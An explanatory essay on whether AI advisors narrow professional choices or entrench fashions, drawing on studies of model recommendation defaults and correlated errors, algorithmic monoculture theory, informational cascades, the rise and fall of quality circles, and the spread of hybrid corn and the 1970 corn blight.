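# Whether AI advisors will entrench current professional fashions and narrow intellectual diversity

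## The worry, and what it would take to show it

An AI advisor is a language model, or an agent built on one, that recommends or makes a professional choice. Engineers ask them which software library to install, managers ask which strategy to follow, and scientists ask which papers to read. People used to take these questions to colleagues, consultants, trade magazines and search engines, and the answers depended a good deal on who was available. The answers may vary much less with AI advisors.

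Take the request "which database should I use?" and suppose that five thousand developers put it to the same model in one month, most of them with little further detail. The model has a default, meaning the option it recommends when the request names none. If that default appears in four answers out of five, four thousand developers hear of the same product at the moment of choosing. A senior colleague with the same habit would have reached a dozen. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, starts from nearly this case, a buyer who asks which payment processor an online store should use. He put 250 such queries to three AI systems, five times each, and for 204 of them at least one brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers. (About a fifth of the queries already named a brand, which inflates the count somewhat.)

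*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) sets out the general worry. Models learn to predict likely text, so they favour common continuations over rare ones. Many people use the same few models, and the output in turn influences what people write and think. The review covers language, perspective and reasoning styles, so separate evidence is needed to show whether the same thing happens to databases and research methods.

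Entrenchment and narrowing get mixed up, but they are separate complaints. Entrenchment means that a leading method keeps its lead longer than its merits warrant. Narrowing means that fewer methods, topics or sources are in use at one time. A database could hold 40% of the market for a decade after it stopped being the best choice, while thirty small rivals share the rest, which would be entrenchment without narrowing. If AI advisors sent 80% of new projects to one database this year and to a different one next year, the range of databases in use would narrow but none would be entrenched.

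A professional fashion is a method whose popularity rises or falls more than evidence of its merit warrants. If the database in the example loses less data and costs less to run than the alternatives, its spread reflects learning, and the disappearance of worse databases is no loss. So we can't tell from a count of methods in use alone whether AI advisors are entrenching a fashion.

An experiment in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate popularity from merit. Each model saw ten skincare products with the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredient description. Only one had a real brand name; the other nine names were invented. Across three models, two languages and four types of product, no model recommended an invented brand. But a careful human shopper might well choose the same way, since a brand's survival in the market is weak evidence of quality. The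 experiment shows that the models favour incumbents when products are otherwise equal, but not that they would reject a better newcomer.

### Where a default comes from

Most of a model's information about databases comes from its corpus, the text on which its developers train it. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment over an enormous number of pages. A product that fills thousands of tutorials is therefore a more likely way to finish the sentence "for a small web shop, use" than one with forty pages of documentation. Żatuchin reasons that if frequency were the only influence, recommendations would be more lopsided than the market, because models are bad at recalling rarely mentioned names.

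Word frequency is a poor guide to which answer models give most often. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models eight times to name one item in each of 96 categories. Oak made up 95% of the answers for a tree. But the leading answer had the highest word frequency of the answers given in only 14 of the 96 categories. Sampling answers in proportion to word frequency would have produced the leading answer 12% of the time on average, whereas the models gave it 63% of the time. Frequency seems to determine which answers are candidates, and something else determines which of them the models choose.

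Some of a model's leanings are in place before any later training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, inserted one metaphor per topic into a small set of examples that teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, then checked whether the model repeated it. When the metaphor was one the model already favoured, such as time as a river, it appeared in 48 to 92% of the outputs. When they compared the topic to a food, such as time as a sandwich, a single example had no effect, and they needed five to seven copies to get the model to repeat it. The extra training strengthened an existing leaning more easily than it introduced a new one.

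Developers then apply preference tuning, a later stage of training that rewards answers that human or machine raters prefer. A tuned model's recommendation can differ from the best-known option. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) found that 102 models mostly gave Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but mostly gave Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common brand changed in this way in 26 of 42 categories, including project management software, where it changed from Trello to Asana. Parikh traced the change using three families of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Pretraining had already tied the eventual pick to sentences phrased as advice, and preference tuning then raised its share by 11 to 24 percentage points. The tuning data is very unlikely to have taught this directly, since the preferred answer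 named the favoured brand only three times in 260,000 pairs of answers from one family's data. Parikh suspects that the change reflects the taste of the judge models that decide which answers count as better, but has no full explanation.

This finding fits poorly with the simplest version of the worry. The brands the models drop are market leaders, and the ones they adopt are mostly smaller brands with a specialist following. If the pattern for professional tools is at all like the one for running shoes, AI advisors might displace a market leader and still send everyone to the same replacement.

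Two further influences come after training. First, the company that builds a product on a model writes standing instructions, which users seldom see and which may restrict answers to certain suppliers. It also chooses settings such as how long the model reasons before replying. Of 25 models in Parikh's census that allow step-by-step reasoning to be switched off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Second, many products let the model look up documents before it answers, so its advice depends partly on a search engine's ranking and can include something published last week. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 models with and without retrieved web pages and found a wider range of distinct claims with them. But a model that can search may not do so. When Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 web search and asked for a recommendation in each of the 42 categories,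 it searched in none of them.

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) also suggests a feedback loop, in which users respond well to familiar recommendations and their responses feed back into the model and strengthen its preference. Such a loop would entrench what was only a default. The mechanism is plausible, but confirming it would require observations over several generations of models.

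### Three ways to be wrong about time

People who complain that AI favours "what is popular" rarely say what period they mean. At least three errors are possible, and they would skew its advice in different directions.

A model might favour what is new, because a new release brings a burst of announcements and enthusiastic blog posts, and raters may like answers that sound up to date. It might instead favour what was current at its training cutoff, the date of the newest text in its training data, and keep recommending it after the profession has moved on. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found a small example in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models without internet access. Only one correctly answered a question that depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, and they attribute the failures to the ruling being too recent for the models' training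 data. Or a model might favour whatever has the most text written about it, and so recommend a method with thirty years of manuals and forum threads over both last year's favourite and this year's.

Comparing a model's advice with its successor's would help distinguish these explanations. Advice frozen at a cutoff stays the same while a version is in service and changes sharply when the next version replaces it. Advice that follows accumulated text barely changes even then. A bias towards novelty would put the models ahead of the profession and make fashions change faster, which is the opposite of entrenchment. Żatuchin repeated his 250 queries in September 2026, seven months after the first round, and found the brands' shares of recommendations almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.994). But he requested the same model versions both times, so the result shows that a version's advice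 holds steady, which the cutoff and accumulated-text explanations both predict.

### Counting the options

Narrowing is the easier of the two complaints to measure. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the shares of all the options in use, written as fractions that add up to one. The concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index or HHI, is the sum of their squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

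It equals 1 when one option has the whole field and 1/n when n options share it equally. Its reciprocal is therefore an effective number of options, meaning how many equally used options would give the observed diversity. Ecologists, who have long counted species this way, often prefer a version based on entropy:

effective number = 1/HHI, or effective number = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

Suppose four databases have 40, 30, 20 and 10% shares of new projects, and a few years later their shares are 70, 15, 10 and 5%.

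| Shares | HHI | 1/HHI | Exponential of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10% | 0.300 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 70, 15, 10, 5% | 0.525 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

All four databases are still being made, so a simple count still gives four. But the profession has lost 43% of its effective variety by the measure that squares each share, and 31% by the one based on entropy. The figures differ because squaring gives more weight to the most popular databases than entropy does. Neither figure depends on which database is most popular or whether it deserves to be.

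Wright and colleagues used the entropy version to measure the diversity of the claims that models make about 155 topics. In most of the model families they tested, diversity rose with successive releases between late 2022 and 2025. The top pages from a Google search were still at least 18.7% more diverse than the output of GPT-5, the most diverse model. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

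### How a better advisor can leave everyone worse off

Less variety can do harm even when the shared advice is better than anything it replaces, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Monoculture means that many people rely on the same advisor, or on advisors that make the same choices and errors.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. A randomly chosen firm hires first and takes the top candidate on its list. The other firm then takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

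If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second always gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would get that evaluator's first choice unless the rival had already taken that person. The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, but that leaves the two firms together with worse hires than if both had kept their evaluators.

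AA is what a firm gets on average when both firms use the algorithm, HH is what it gets when both use human evaluators, and HA is what it gets when it keeps its evaluator and its rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a human, HA is higher than AA, because a firm benefits when its ranking is independent of its rival's. At some higher level of accuracy, HA and AA are equal. By the second condition, HA is below HH, because a rival with a better ranking leaves weaker candidates to choose from. So at this point AA = HA < HH. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each firm does best by adopting it whatever the other does, yet AA is still below HH.

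The loss is small in the cases that Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan computed. One example with three candidates loses about 4% of the total value, and one with three firms lowers each firm's outcome from 0.552 to 0.551. When the algorithm is far more accurate than the humans, the effect disappears and sharing is best. The effect never appears under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of ranking errors. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved a general limit on the loss. With any number of firms and advisors, selfish choices yield at least half of the best achievable total, provided that candidates' values are never negative and that each advisor is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without the condition about order, no limit holds. They call the result reassuring, but it still allows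 a large loss, up to half of the best achievable total.

The model also applies only where there is rivalry, as when only one firm can hire a given candidate. Market positions are somewhat rival too, and so are research questions, since the second team to publish gets less credit. But any number of developers can use the same database, and they often gain from doing so because help and compatible tools become easier to find.

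### Shared mistakes

For databases, the relevant argument is about correlated error, which does not depend on rivalry. Suppose eleven advisors are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right about 92% of the time, because six or more advisors are seldom wrong together. If a single shared advisor that is right 80% of the time replaces them all, each person who used to rely on one advisor is better off. But a group that could have pooled the eleven opinions falls from 92% accuracy to 80%, and it has no other advisor to help it notice when the shared one is wrong.

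Full independence is unrealistic because human experts read the same textbooks and go to the same conferences. Suppose the eleven all follow one common source, which is right 70% of the time, on some fraction of questions and judge independently on the rest. Once that fraction passes about 55%, the single better advisor is right more often than the group. Much of the argument over AI advice therefore depends on how correlated the human advisors already were, which people seldom measure.

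Consulting several models does not restore that independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where two models both got a four-option question wrong. On one public leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. In the Colombian law test, Manrique and colleagues found that a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

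### Compared with what?

The one-third figure in the leaderboard comparison is a baseline, the agreement to expect if nothing unusual is going on. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) showed that the measured excess agreement depends heavily on this baseline. Some questions are hard and some wrong options are tempting, so even unconnected models will tend to make the same mistakes. In the paper's reanalysis of the leaderboard data, which allowed for differences in difficulty, much of the excess agreement vanished and some turned slightly negative.

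Jo and colleagues' method can also hide monoculture, because it estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the correlation shrank to noise, because a mistake shared by all the models made the question appear hard. The correlation returned as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. They advise choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, trying several, and investigating why the results differ when they do. On a second, more varied leaderboard, they concluded that some monoculture remained, since the models clustered by developer.

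For professional advice, whether AI advisors agree with each other more than the people they replace is probably a better standard than statistical independence. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) identifies the human baseline as the point on which studies of homogenisation differ. Parikh's census includes a human baseline. In 14 everyday categories, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people. But those people were American undergraduates listing trees and vegetables around 2004. Consultants who all attended the same business schools might score much closer to the models.

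A claim that AI advisors are entrenching a fashion or narrowing a profession therefore has four questions to answer.

1. Do the models share a default? This takes repeated requests, to several models, that don't name an option.
2. Does the default follow popularity or merit? Someone has to measure merit separately from popularity, and in many professions nobody has.
3. Does the advice change practice? People ignore recommendations, and they also accept ones they would have arrived at unaided, so records of what people go on to use count for more than transcripts of what the models recommended.
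4. Compared with which human baseline? The candidates include a single colleague, a pooled group of experts, a page of search results and the same profession ten years earlier, and a model can look narrow beside one of them and broad beside another.

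## Quality circles: how a management fashion rose and fell before AI

A quality circle is a small group of employees, usually six to twelve, that meets regularly to solve problems in its own area of work. A circle on an assembly line might investigate why one part keeps arriving scratched and propose a fix to management. The idea came from Japan, where the Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers began promoting circles in 1962 so that supervisors and workers could study quality control together. Many American companies adopted circles in the early 1980s, and most of the large ones had dropped them by 1987. The episode gives some idea of how far consultants, journalists and business schools can narrow a profession without language models.

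### Five years in America

In *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson (1996) tracked the fashion for quality circles by counting the articles on them that ABI Inform, a database of business periodicals, listed each year. The count rose quickly in the early 1980s, fell after 1983 and was back at its old level by 1986. He also measured the thickness of the International Association of Quality Circles' yearly proceedings, which grew and shrank in much the same way.

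Articles are only talk, but adoption followed a similar course. Lawler and Mohrman (1985), in *Quality Circles After the Fad*, cite a 1982 study by the New York Stock Exchange in which 44% of companies with more than 500 employees had circles. Nearly three quarters of those programmes had started after 1980. So about a third of the larger American companies took up the same method within roughly two years. A later survey that Abrahamson cites found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted circles in the 1980s had abandoned them by 1987. (How many of the 500 had adopted them is unclear. Lawler and Mohrman, who had no hard data, put it at "over 90" companies, and Abrahamson reports their estimate as 90%.)

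The enthusiasm came mainly from the success of Japanese cars, steel and electronics, which the press and many academics put down to Japanese management. Circles were also easy to buy. Lawler and Mohrman describe how an executive could get a package of training and materials for a fixed price, start with a few groups and close them if they became a nuisance. The circles could only make suggestions, so managers gave up no authority. In several of the companies Lawler and Mohrman studied, the chief executive had seen a television programme or read a magazine article about circles and told the personnel department to set some up.

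The trouble usually began when a circle presented its first proposals to middle managers, who had no role in the circle and often rejected its ideas or delayed acting on them. Many of the ideas they approved were never carried out. Programmes that got past this stage expanded and became more expensive. When executives tried to document the early savings, they often found less than the estimates on which they had based the expansion. Lawler and Mohrman thought this disappointment, together with the running costs, was the most serious threat to programmes that had lasted this long.

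In Japan the decline was much slower. Government survey figures in Ogawa (2022), *Cooperation for Problem-Solving*, show that the share of workplaces with circles fell from 84% in 1984 to 43% in 2004 at companies with 5,000 or more employees, and from 75% to 56% at those with 1,000 to 4,999. Many companies still had circles in 2020, when the specialist monthly magazine was selling or distributing 16,000 copies an issue. Ogawa attributes the circles' survival to the training courses, journals and conferences that supported them. At one Toshiba factory, the circles that presented their work used an average of 0.4 standard problem-solving methods each in the early 1970s and 4.1 in the early 1990s. Toshiba nevertheless abolished its circles in 1998 and brought in Six Sigma, a quality programme from the United States.

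The survival of circles in Japan doesn't prove that they worked, and Ogawa reports that some had become a formality even in their heyday. But the American version left out parts of the Japanese method. Japanese circles put more weight on statistics, and their members usually received a bonus that depended on the company's results. The American collapse was therefore a poor test of the Japanese method. Japan's export success had also been poor evidence that circles would work in the United States, so Americans both adopted and abandoned them without good evidence.

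### Why managers wanted something new

Abrahamson argues that such episodes occur because shareholders, employees and other interested parties expect managers to use efficient means to important ends, and to improve those means over time. Often nobody can tell which means are efficient, so managers show competence by using methods that other people believe to be efficient. The expectation of improvement keeps each of these beliefs short-lived, because a profession that believed in the same method for decades would not appear to be making progress. Abrahamson expected fashions to be shorter and more frequent in countries with a stronger belief in progress, such as the United States. The contrast with Japan fits this prediction, but comparing two countries is a weak test.

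Abrahamson calls consulting firms, management gurus, business schools and the business press "fashion setters". They invent management techniques or pick up ones that managers have invented, choose a few that they think will appeal, and publish a case for each. They must persuade managers that their companies fall short in some important way and that the technique is the best remedy. For quality circles, the case could be little more than that Japan had used them during its economic miracle, so American firms that adopted them could expect a miracle too.

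Abrahamson thinks managers had their own reasons for adopting new techniques. Many were trying to find out how to meet real competition from Japan. Other motives had less to do with performance. A well-regarded company may adopt a new technique partly to distinguish itself from less well-regarded ones, which gives it a reason to move on once they copy it. Old techniques can also return. Abrahamson's count of articles on employee stock ownership rose and fell three times between 1914 and 1986.

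Fashion setters compete to be early, and academics tend to be late. In *Where do management fashions come from, and how long do they stay?*, Spell (1999) examined five fashions, including quality circles, and found support for the hypothesis that fashions appear in the popular press before the academic literature. To the extent that careful evaluations come from academics, many managers will have decided whether to adopt a fashion before an evaluation exists.

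The tone of the writing changed along with its volume. Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999) found that writing about quality circles was emotional, enthusiastic and poorly reasoned while they were gaining popularity, and calmer and more qualified while they were losing it. They see this as evidence of superstitious learning, in which people are convinced they have learned something but are mistaken about which actions produced which results. The label seems a little harsh for a single fashion, because writers learning from real disappointments would also start out keen and become more careful. It fits better if the next method meets with the same excitement, and quality circles did give way to a series of related fashions known as total quality management, which extended the pursuit of quality to the whole company.

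### How two good trials can persuade a thousand managers

A poor method can spread even among managers who reason well. The standard explanation is the informational cascade, which the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992. In a cascade, each person finds it sensible to copy earlier choices, regardless of their own evidence.

Suppose managers decide one after another whether to adopt quality circles, and each starts out thinking circles are as likely to work as not. Each runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They can see what earlier managers decided, but not how those managers' trials went. A manager who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by the private trial. Now suppose circles don't work, but the first two trials happen to go well.

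| Manager | Own trial | Chance that circles work, as the manager sees it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Good | 70% | Adopt |
| 2nd | Good | 84% | Adopt |
| 3rd | Bad | 70% | Adopt |
| 4th | Bad | 70% | Adopt |
| 1,000th | Bad | 70% | Adopt |

The third manager can infer from the first two adoptions that both trials went well. The third manager's own trial went badly, which cancels out one good trial and leaves the other, so the manager adopts. The fourth manager can work out that the third would have adopted whatever the trial showed, so the third adoption carries no information. The fourth manager is therefore in the same position as the third, as is everyone who follows. By the thousandth adoption, hundreds of trials have gone badly, each known only to the manager who ran it.

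The first two trials are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next pair of managers starts afresh. So the group settles on the right answer in about 84% of cases (49 out of 58). If all thousand managers had published their trials, the majority result would almost always have been right. A single AI advisor that every manager follows would therefore need to be right about 84% of the time to do as well as managers who copy each other, but nearly all the time to do as well as managers who pool their results.

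A cascade also breaks easily, because so little evidence supports it. Suppose someone publishes one bad trial that is as reliable as the private ones. The shared estimate that circles work then falls from 84% to 70%. The next manager whose own trial goes badly is at 50%, so she follows her trial's result and declines. From then on, managers' decisions again reveal how their own trials went.

*Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* gives quality circles as an example of an innovation whose benefits are hard to quantify, and argues that such innovations are likely to spread through bandwagons. But quality circles would have risen just as rapidly if companies had copied each other only to look modern, and article counts can't show whether they did.

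### What companies gained by following

There is better evidence on whether companies benefit from looking modern. In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) studied 100 of the largest industrial corporations in the United States. By the early 1990s the popular methods were quality programmes, work teams and employee empowerment. They measured a company's connection with these methods in three ways: the number of press articles linking the company to them, adjusted for company size; the share of the company's press coverage that linked it to them; and whether an earlier interview study had listed the company as making a serious effort to put total quality management into practice, which was true of 36 of the 100.

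Companies that the press linked more closely to management fashions performed no better financially, as measured by combined returns on sales, assets and equity. A larger share of such coverage in 1994 was associated with worse performance in 1995, but Staw and Epstein found no effect over three to five years.

Companies linked to the popular methods did, however, have better reputations in *Fortune* magazine's annual survey, in which executives and financial analysts rate companies in industries they know. Even after allowing for size and past performance, these companies were more admired and scored higher for innovation and quality of management. Between 1991 and 1995, those that had put total quality management into practice gained about a third of a point on the others, when the average score was 6.7 and the standard deviation 0.9. Press coverage added to a company's reputation beyond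 the effect of what it had put into practice. But the raters gave these companies no extra credit for financial soundness or use of assets, where they could check their impressions against the accounts.

Chief executives whose companies had a stronger connection also received higher salaries and bonuses, but no more long-term pay, which companies usually tie to performance targets.

These are correlations, and an ambitious company might court the press and pay its chief executive well for reasons unrelated to teams or empowerment. Staw and Epstein also point out that company accounts may be too coarse to show a benefit that would appear in one plant's defect rate, and that a method stops explaining differences between companies once most of them use it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* offers some support for the finding about reputation,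 describing a study of 109 large companies. The more often the press mentioned a company alongside an information technology that was gaining popularity, the better its reputation score was the following year.

So a manager can benefit from adopting a popular method even if it does nothing for the company. Managers would have the same incentive to accept a conventional answer from an AI advisor without asking for another.

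### When the standard advice was right

Conventional advice can also be very good, and the strongest evidence for this comes from a randomised trial. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) gave randomly chosen Indian textile plants free consulting on modern management practices and compared them with a control group. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports 17 firms, all large and based around Mumbai, while the International Growth Centre (2011), which funded the project, mentions 20 firms with about 300 employees each.

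According to J-PAL, the factory floors were often dirty and disorganised, and many stores of yarn and spare parts had no formal system. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so frequent that on average 19% of the workforce checked and mended cloth. A major international consulting firm diagnosed the problems, then gave four months of advice. The published version of *Does Management Matter?* reports that the new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years, they also led the firms to open more plants.

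Here one advisor brought factories closer to the same international standard, and they produced more as a result. The factories probably became more alike, but ending practices like storing spare parts in heaps had no obvious downside. Because the researchers chose the plants at random, this is much stronger evidence about cause and effect than the correlations in Staw and Epstein's study.

The two findings are compatible. The Indian plants lacked basic practices, whereas the largest American corporations were choosing among refinements that many of their competitors were also adopting. Abrahamson (1991) allowed for this in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, arguing that the processes that spread efficient innovations may coexist with others that spread inefficient ones. An AI advisor that gives every manager the textbook answer could therefore do a lot of good where few managers have had access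 to that advice, and much less at companies that already follow it.

The trial compared plants that received standard advice with plants that did not, so it can't show whether less standard advice would have worked even better. It also can't show whether the advice would have worked without the consultants, who helped the plants for months. A manager who gets the same recommendations from a chatbot has to put them into practice alone, and a significant share of quality circle programmes ended because nobody carried out the ideas that managers had approved.

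### What ends a fashion

Human advisors set a demanding baseline for the claim that AI narrows management, because they persuaded about a third of the larger American companies to adopt quality circles in roughly two years. But the method did not become entrenched, and most of the big companies that adopted it had dropped it before the decade was over. If AI advisors turn out worse than this, it may be because they keep a method in place after human advisors would have dropped it. Whether they do depends on how they affect the forces that ended the fashion for quality circles.

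Disappointing results were one of these forces, and their effect would depend heavily on how far managers trust the advisor. Suppose they believe it is right 95% of the time and it recommends quality circles, so that the odds that circles work are 19 to 1. In the cascade example, each bad trial multiplies the odds by 3/7. A manager who knows of three bad trials still puts the chance that circles work at 60%, and only a fourth brings it below half, whereas two were enough to bring it down to 50% in the cascade. The managers are correct to hold on if the advisor really is right 95% of the time, but if they overrate it, they will stick with its mistakes despite evidence that would have broken a human cascade. On the other hand, an advisor that could draw on results from many companies would in effect make the private trials public, and a method as disappointing as the American quality circle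 might never reach a third of them.

Critics may have contributed less to the decline than one would expect. Lawler and Mohrman published their warning in January 1985, when the number of articles about quality circles was already falling. It probably mattered more that consultants and journalists make a living from new ideas and so had reason to move on. Abrahamson and Fairchild found that the life of a fashion depends on when the different kinds of promoters start and stop promoting it. An AI advisor does not depend on selling new methods. A model with a training cutoff in early 1983 would have been trained mostly on enthusiastic articles about circles, and without access to newer documents it would have kept recommending them for as long as people used it. Its successor, trained on the later doubts as well, might have advised against circles from its release. In that case the fashion would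 have lasted longer and ended more abruptly, with many companies being advised against circles in the same month. Models that look up recent articles would soften this effect.

A shared advisor seems most likely to strengthen the search for novelty, at least among prominent companies. Advice that every company receives doesn't set any of them apart, so by Abrahamson's reasoning, a company that wants to look advanced should tire of it sooner and either ask the model for something less common or pay a consultant for it. Smaller companies have less to gain from looking original and less money for consultants, so they might keep following the default advice for years after prominent companies have dropped it.

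## Hybrid corn: when rapid agreement helps and when it is dangerous

Iowa's farmers adopted hybrid corn far more completely than American managers adopted quality circles, and kept using it. According to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Pioneer Turns 100* (2026), hybrids covered less than 1% of the state's corn acres in 1932, 6% in 1935 and about 99% in 1942. The new seed was better, at least by the end of that period, so farmers who waited any longer harvested less each year than they could have. But by 1970 most American hybrids shared a hidden weakness, and the country lost about 15% of its corn in one season.

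### How Iowa made up its mind

Traditional corn is open-pollinated. The wind carries pollen from plant to plant, and the farmer saves the best ears for seed. Breeders make hybrids by inbreeding several lines of corn and then crossing them. The hybrids are more vigorous than ordinary corn, but this vigor fades if the farmer replants seed from the hybrid crop, so hybrid growers have to buy new seed every year.

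In 1942 Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State, had his assistant Neal Gross interview 300 farmers in the communities of Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. Their paper, *The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities* (1943), analysed 259 farmers, all but two of whom had adopted hybrids between 1928 and 1941. Few adopted in the first years, then adoptions rose steeply and tailed off, so the running total followed an S-shaped curve. Farmers most often first heard of the seed from a salesman, but neighbours persuaded them to try it. In a later bulletin, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross noted that some farmers used hybrids at least ten years before others. The average Iowa farmer took seven years from hearing of hybrids to adopting them, according to *How Farm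 People Accept New Ideas*.

Farmers spent part of that time testing. The economist Zvi Griliches (1960) pointed out in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that almost none planted hybrids on all their corn land at the first attempt. Pioneer, the seed company that Henry A. Wallace founded in 1926, encouraged testing by offering reluctant farmers free seed for half their land and taking half of the extra crop as payment. Sutch (2008) reports in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* that its salesmen typically made this offer to one farmer on each lane, hoping the neighbours would take an interest. Neighbours could see the hybrid growing next to the old variety all summer, whereas in the cascade example each manager's trial of quality circles stayed private.

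### Whether the early adopters were right

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the same type of curve, the logistic, to each state and to smaller districts:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share of corn land under hybrids in year t. K is the ceiling at which the share levels off, a sets the starting date, and b sets the speed. The share climbs from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in four years if b is 1 and in eight years if b is 0.5.

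Profit explained much of the variation in all three numbers. Griliches estimated that hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn wherever farmers grew them, so they added the most bushels where yields were already high. Farmers there switched fastest, especially if they grew a lot of corn. Starting dates depended on the seed producers, who had to breed separate hybrids for each region and went first to the biggest markets. Good hybrids began to appear in the South only in the mid-1940s. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, the share stopped at 30 to 60%, because the seed did not pay for itself on poor land. An advisor that gave every farmer in 1940 the answer that was right for Iowa would have misled many of them.

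Sutch disputes that hybrids were clearly worth buying at first, even in Iowa. In the state's field trials from 1926 to 1933, they yielded 9.3% more on average, which came to less than four bushels an acre on a typical farm. The seed cost about $3 an acre, so with corn at 32 cents a bushel, its price in 1931 and 1932, a farmer needed about nine extra bushels an acre to break even. Sutch attributes the early adoptions to salesmanship, some of it by the federal Department of Agriculture, which Wallace ran from 1933 while keeping a financial interest in Pioneer. Droughts followed in 1934 and 1936. The head of another seed company recalled that in 1936 hybrids yielded about twice as much as other corn in many parts of Iowa. The next year, their share of the state's corn land rose by 21 percentage points.

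Sutch's calculation depends a good deal on Depression prices. At the late-1920s price of 85 cents, three and a half extra bushels would have covered the same seed bill. Still, it seems wrong to count all the delay as a loss, since farmers who held out probably saved money in 1932 and probably lost some in 1940. Much of the early writing in favour of hybrids came from people who sold seed. Wallace himself edited the leading farm magazine until 1933 and promoted hybrids in it. A language model trained on the farm press of 1932 might have recommended hybrids several years too early, although the advice would have seemed right by 1937.

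### One weakness behind many hybrids

To produce hybrid seed, a company plants two lines of corn side by side and lets one pollinate the other. It has to stop the seed-bearing line from pollinating itself, and for decades crews did this by pulling off the tassels, the male flowers, by hand. In the 1960s companies found it cheaper to use plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which make no viable pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus. A corn plant gets it from its female parent, so breeders could put the same cytoplasm into hybrids that otherwise had different ancestors. An estimated 85 to 90% of the corn American farmers grew in 1970 contained the Texas cytoplasm, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

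The gene that stopped the pollen had another effect. It made the plants highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease in the United States. Between February and June 1970 the new strain spread through Florida, Georgia and neighbouring states. Wet winds carried its spores north, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. The national harvest fell about 700 million bushels short of the 4.8 billion forecast, or roughly 15%. Bauer's figure includes the effects of a drought in the western Corn Belt, so the blight alone took somewhat less. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, also gives 15% and puts the cost at $1 billion, or at least $6 billion in 2015 money. (The 25% in AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* is well above the scholarly estimates.)

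Farmers could choose among many hybrids, but in the spring of 1970 the Illinois plant scientist Art Hooker was already warning that the variety in their inbred parents hid a uniform cytoplasm. Counting hybrids would not have revealed this danger. If all the other cytoplasms count as a single alternative, the effective number in use was only 1.2 or 1.3. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* argues more generally that a crop is vulnerable when its plants share a trait that exposes them to the same threat, and that uniformity alone does not make it vulnerable. American chestnut trees were genetically varied, but a fungus still killed nearly all of them. The mistakes shared by AI models from different companies are the same kind of weakness.

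The crop recovered quickly. For 1971, growers found more seed with normal cytoplasm than expected, and a relatively large share went to the areas the blight had hit hardest. Bauer gives most of the credit to the weather, because a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August held the fungus back, and yields that year were the highest on record. Seed companies went back to removing tassels, which they could do because normal cytoplasm was still available. Hybrid growers buy seed every year anyway, so the change didn't require anyone to abandon an old investment.

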